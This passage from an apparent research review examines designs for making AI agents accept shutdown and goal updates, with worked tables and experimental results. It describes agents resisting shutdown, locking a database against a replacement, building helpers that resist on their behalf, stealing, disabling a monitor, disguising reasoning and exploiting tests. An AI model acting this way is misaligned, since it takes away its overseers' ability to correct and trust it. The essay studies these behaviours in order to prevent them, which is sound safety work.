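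Here "preference" describes only behaviour. The agent prefers an option if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Thornley argues that this does not imply an agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to resist, because agents in the real world never choose outright how long they run. The coding agent might be stopped early or late whatever it does, so its actions only change the odds of each.

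For such choices, Thornley also assumes that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to shift the odds between them. Someone equally happy with every flavour on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel won't bribe the owner to bias the spin. Thornley uses this and some other conditions to prove that the agent compares its options separately for each length and ignores how likely each length is. It acts as if nothing it did could affect the odds of an early stop.

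Suppose there is an 80% chance that the operators will stop the coding agent at hour four, and the agent can lower that chance to 30% by giving up 2 points of work early on.

| Choice | Points if stopped at hour 4 | Points if it runs to hour 10 | Chance of an early stop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work steadily | 4 | 10 | 80% | 5.2 |
| Resist, then work | 2 | 8 | 30% | 6.2 |

An ordinary agent resists because it expects to earn 6.2 by resisting and only 5.2 by working steadily. Thornley's agent works steadily because that earns more at either length. It treats q as zero in the decision rule, so any positive c deters it from resisting.

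If c is also zero, the two options tie. The laundry robot with two spare minutes faces such a tie, and Thornley's conditions don't stop it from securing itself. Thornley expects these cases to be rare, because an agent can nearly always put spare resources towards its goal. Operators can also make resistance set the agent back slightly. Training the agent to dislike resisting would help even if the dislike were weak and unreliable, since it would only need to break a tie.

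An agent that ignores the odds of being stopped can also be reckless. Thornley describes an agent that earns money for its user. It can earn $1 legally, with a 1% chance of being shut down before it earns another $100, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of being shut down before it earns the $100. Working legally brings in $100 on average and stealing brings in $3, but the agent steals because stealing brings in $1 more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley answers that people can then shut it down without resistance and retrain it to count theft as bad.

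A trajectory's length depends only on when the shutdown signal arrives, so a robot can accept shutdown and still protect itself from accidents, for example by waiting for traffic to clear before it crosses a road. The Q-learning agents in the whisky test failed to combine the two.

Thornley concedes that these agents may also manage the news, for example by building a robot in advance that will resist on their behalf if the news is good. Making the robot expensive would deter them. The proposal guarantees nothing about helpers in general, although an agent that copies itself would produce helpers with the same preferences.

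### A change of goal that leaves the length the same

Suppose the operators plan to move the coding agent to another project at hour four and run it until hour ten as before. Every possible trajectory is now ten hours long. The agent has ordinary preferences between all of them, so it weighs the odds. With the figures in the table above, working steadily is again worth 5.2 points on average and resisting is worth 6.2, so the agent resists the move, although it would have accepted a shutdown.

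Operators can avoid this by sending the shutdown signal at hour four, changing the agent's goal while it is off, and starting it again. Under the original agent's preferences, its trajectory ended at hour four, and it would not give up work to make the shutdown less likely.

Same-length preferences remove an agent's reason to avoid being replaced, but if the agent cares what its replacement does, it still has a reason to interfere with the replacement. Suppose its goal is to maximize the number of records in a database at hour ten, it is certain to be stopped at hour four, and its replacement will undo three hours of its work. The agent can't change when it is stopped, but it can still prefer one four-hour trajectory to another. It would give up almost three hours' worth of records to lock the database so that the replacement couldn't undo anything.

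### Training agents to be neutral about length

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of training these preferences. The agent faces the same situation many times, 32 in the experiments, and earns less for lengths it has already chosen often. It can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then do as well as possible within it.

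A coin's value is first divided by the most that the agent could have collected at the length it chose. The result is then multiplied by

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, i is the number of the current attempt, k is the number of available lengths, and n is how often the agent has already chosen this length. Let λ be 0.9, with two lengths available. If the agent chose the short one in its first two attempts, choosing it again multiplies the reward by 0.9, while switching to the long one multiplies it by about 1.11.

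The researchers first trained agents to collect coins in small grids, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. They scored neutrality from 0, for an agent that always picks the same run length, to 1, for one that picks each of two lengths half the time. Usefulness was the share of available coins an agent collected, given the length it chose. On new grids, agents trained with two standard methods, PPO and A2C, scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. Both scored 0.74 for usefulness, 11% and 18% higher than agents trained with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suspect that the randomness kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

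Two small language models were also trained on 2,048 multiple-choice questions about short and long runs. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave the long run a probability of 99.5% and Llama-3.1-8B gave it 78.9%. Afterwards, both probabilities were close to 50%, and the models almost never chose a worse run over a better one of the same length.

A further test of 500 questions closely resembles the calculation in the table. One option made a longer run more likely and raised the overall expected score, but lowered the score for every run length. Thornley's agent should reject that option, although an ordinary agent that maximises expected score should take it.

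| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after training | Questions where this was the model's most likely choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

The models trained only on choices with certain outcomes, so the change in these uncertain choices is evidence that the training generalised. But operators can't rely on a model that still gives resistance a probability of 30%. When the researchers changed the setup so that influencing shutdown didn't lower the score, or raised it at each length, Qwen responded roughly as the theory predicts, but Llama still tended to avoid it, even when it would have scored better. Llama may have learned to avoid that kind of option rather than to ignore length. In an earlier version of the experiment, training reduced the rate at which a smaller Llama model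 chose to influence a human overseer from 91% to 47%.

All of these tests used simple grids or labelled options. Cullen and colleagues plan to try the method on agents that use computers and command lines.

### A goal that accepts updates

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes a way to convert almost any goal into one that gives an agent no reason to resist updates. It covers shutdown as well, because Hudson treats a shutdown as one kind of update. The conversion has three parts:

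1. The agent gains the ability to refuse any update at no cost. It then has no reason to give up anything to stop people from sending one.
2. Each action earns a reward equal to the agent's own prediction of how well the original goal would go if it took that action and refused all updates. It earns this reward even if it accepts them.
3. The agent earns a small bonus, δ, for accepting.

The agent receives its reward after it chooses an action but before it carries the action out, and cares about no later reward. A change at hour four therefore can't affect anything it values, and L is zero. The coding agent's options, with δ at 0.1, are as follows:

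| Choice | Value under the original goal | Value under the converted goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work steadily, refuse the change | 10 | 10 |
| Block the change, refuse any that gets through | 8 | 8 |
| Block the change, accept any that gets through | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| Work steadily, accept the change | 5.2 | 10.1 |

Accepting the change without resisting is the agent's worst option under the original goal but its best under the converted goal, by the amount of the bonus. Hudson also shows that an agent with the converted goal will let people override an action it has already started.

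Hudson proves that until the first update arrives, the converted goal leads to results as good as the original's. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't include its own preservation, and that the same action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has. It doesn't cover what happens after the update. Because the agent plans as though it will refuse every update, it may leave the billing system dismantled when one arrives, like the agents described earlier that ignore future changes to their reward.

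Hudson acknowledges two further limits. First, the design doesn't discourage an agent from preventing updates if it loses nothing by it, so operators should make their channels at least slightly difficult to disrupt. Second, to cover helpers, the goal must be extended with a penalty for creating agents that don't accept updates, which assumes that designers can list the actions that would create them. There is also a risk that training fails to instil the converted goal, in which case the free refusal gives the agent an easy way to disobey.

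Hudson tried the idea in a version of the off-switch test with two sources of interruption, one official and one unofficial. The agents were supposed to disable the unofficial source and obey the official one, which sent a signal 90% of the time. Over 64 training runs, agents with the converted goal accepted the official shutdown in 89% of cases. Agents trained in the ordinary way accepted it in 6%, and a large reward for accepting raised that only to 9%. Agents that had no way to refuse learned to disable the official signal in advance in 62.5% of runs. When no official signal could arrive, agents with the converted goal always reached their target.

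Another experiment tested goal modification. An agent earned reward for picking any fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. Agents trained in the ordinary way refused about 95% of the updates. Those that couldn't refuse mostly avoided supervised fruit. Agents with the converted goal refused none, and their choices most closely matched those of agents trained in a world without updates. A large reward for updates worked almost as well, but agents sometimes passed over ripe fruit to get themselves updated.

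Hudson also described the converted goal to three language models in a prompt. The models had to write code for tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if it detected this plan in their reasoning. When their goal was simply to pass and they knew they could disable the monitor, they chose to do so 73% of the time. With the converted goal, they did so 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%.

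The converted goal made the models accept being stopped, but they still tried to exploit the tests about 92% of the time. Hudson changed only the prompt, so the results show that models can follow a description of such a goal, not that training would reliably produce it.

### Putting obedience first

The remaining approach raises c until no job is worth disobeying for. Nayebi gives an agent five separate scores for whether it waits for a person's decision, keeps its off switch working, tells the truth, avoids closing off future options, and does its task well. The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights chosen so that a better task score can never make up for a safety failure.

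Suppose the task score ranges from −10 to 10 and has a weight of 1. Weights of 44, 23, 22 and 21 for the four safety scores, in the order above, meet Nayebi's conditions if every irreversible action incurs the maximum penalty. An agent that acts without waiting drops from +1 to −1 on the first score and loses 2 × 44 = 88 points. It could gain at most 44 + 21 + 20 = 85 points on honesty, caution and the task combined, so an optimal agent always waits.

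A deadline helps here, as it does with a trained dislike of interfering, by limiting how much the agent could gain. If the maximum task score were 1,000 instead of 10, the safety weights would have to be about a hundred times as large.

Trained agents would have to learn the scores, and would learn them imperfectly. Nayebi proves that, with the weights above, the probability that such an agent fails in a single round is at most about 1.67 × ε, where ε is the agent's planning error plus four times the largest error in its learned total score. An ε of 0.1 allows failures in up to 17% of rounds, so the learned scores have to be very accurate in every situation. Increasing the weights widens the safety margins but also magnifies errors in the scores they multiply.

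The single-round theorem covers shutting the agent down but not replacing its goal. Designers could perhaps extend the first score to cover new instructions. The design would also slow the agent down, because the agent always prefers to wait for a person's reply. Waiting might be acceptable before deleting the old billing system but would be impractical before each of the thousands of small steps in a ten-hour job.

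Nayebi argues for separate scores partly because of an impossibility result. In a class of environments where the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its reward, no single reward added up over time can meet all of Soares and colleagues' requirements. Hudson's design uses a single reward without contradicting this result, because the result applies to agents that give later rewards some weight and Hudson's agent gives them none.

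### How much performance the designs give up

Thorstad objects that some solutions to the shutdown problem, Thornley's in particular, impose a high *safety tax*, meaning that they make an agent safer by making it worse at its job. Thorstad compares Thornley's agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because they will have more money that way whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion. That person overlooks the fact that paying makes jail less likely.

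Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press a button and collect one worth 4 in a longer run. A neutral agent chooses each run half the time and averages 3. If the coin in the longer run were worth 1,000, the neutral agent would average 501, while an ordinary agent would always choose the longer run and get 1,000. Thorstad points out that this loss can grow without limit as the longer run improves. With two possible run lengths, the loss stays below half of what the ordinary agent gets, though it could be a larger share with more lengths.

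The gains of 11% and 18% that Cullen and colleagues report don't answer this objection. Their measure of usefulness compares an agent only with others that run for the same length of time, so the neutral agent scores a perfect 1 in both of these examples. They acknowledge that this differs from ordinary usefulness, which they plan to test later.

Thornley's partial reply is that agents in the real world wouldn't choose a length at random. They would do their best at every length and only refuse to give anything up to change the odds of each one. But that refusal can still cause a large loss. Suppose a routine schedule will stop an end-only coding agent at hour nine, when it is 95% sure it would finish by hour ten. A one-minute message would probably persuade the operators to wait. An ordinary agent would send it, and most operators would be glad. Thornley's agent wouldn't, because the message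 takes a minute and gains it nothing at either length. The operators could recover much of this loss by checking on an agent's progress before they stop it.

Thorstad doesn't make the same case against the other designs, and it doesn't easily apply to them. An agent with compensation or with Hudson's converted goal works as hard as an ordinary one until the change comes, and in Hudson's experiments it performed no worse when no official signal could arrive. It may do better, because it puts no effort into protecting itself. The drawback for operators comes later, when a change arrives and the agent hasn't prepared for it.

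Whether such a design is worth its drawbacks depends on how likely agents are to resist without it. In the experiments on interrupted coding tasks, several models nearly always stopped when they could verify who was asking. A design that slows every step of a ten-hour job would be hard to justify for an agent like that. A precaution with little overhead, such as dividing the job into shorter episodes, might still be worthwhile.

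| Design | Effect on the decision rule | Removes the reason to resist shutdown? | Removes the reason to resist goal modification? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only between episodes | L is zero | Yes | Yes | Nobody can correct the agent during the job |
| Short episodes that people renew | L is zero at each renewal and small in between | Yes at each renewal, and usually in between | Yes at each renewal, and usually in between | Suits only tasks that people can divide and score in parts |
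| Compensation | L is zero if the payment is accurate | Yes | Yes | The agent has no reason to keep the shutdown mechanism working |
| Same-length preferences | The agent treats q as zero | Yes, if resisting costs the agent anything | Only if people shut the agent down first and it doesn't care what its replacement does | The agent ignores the risk of being stopped, even when it should avoid it |
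| Corrigibility transformation | L is zero, and refusing loses a small bonus | Yes, if preventing the shutdown costs the agent anything | Yes, if preventing the update costs the agent anything | The agent may leave work half-finished when a change arrives |
| Strict priority for obedience | c is larger than any possible gain | Yes, if the learned scores are accurate | Not covered by the single-round theorem | The agent waits for a person's decision before acting |
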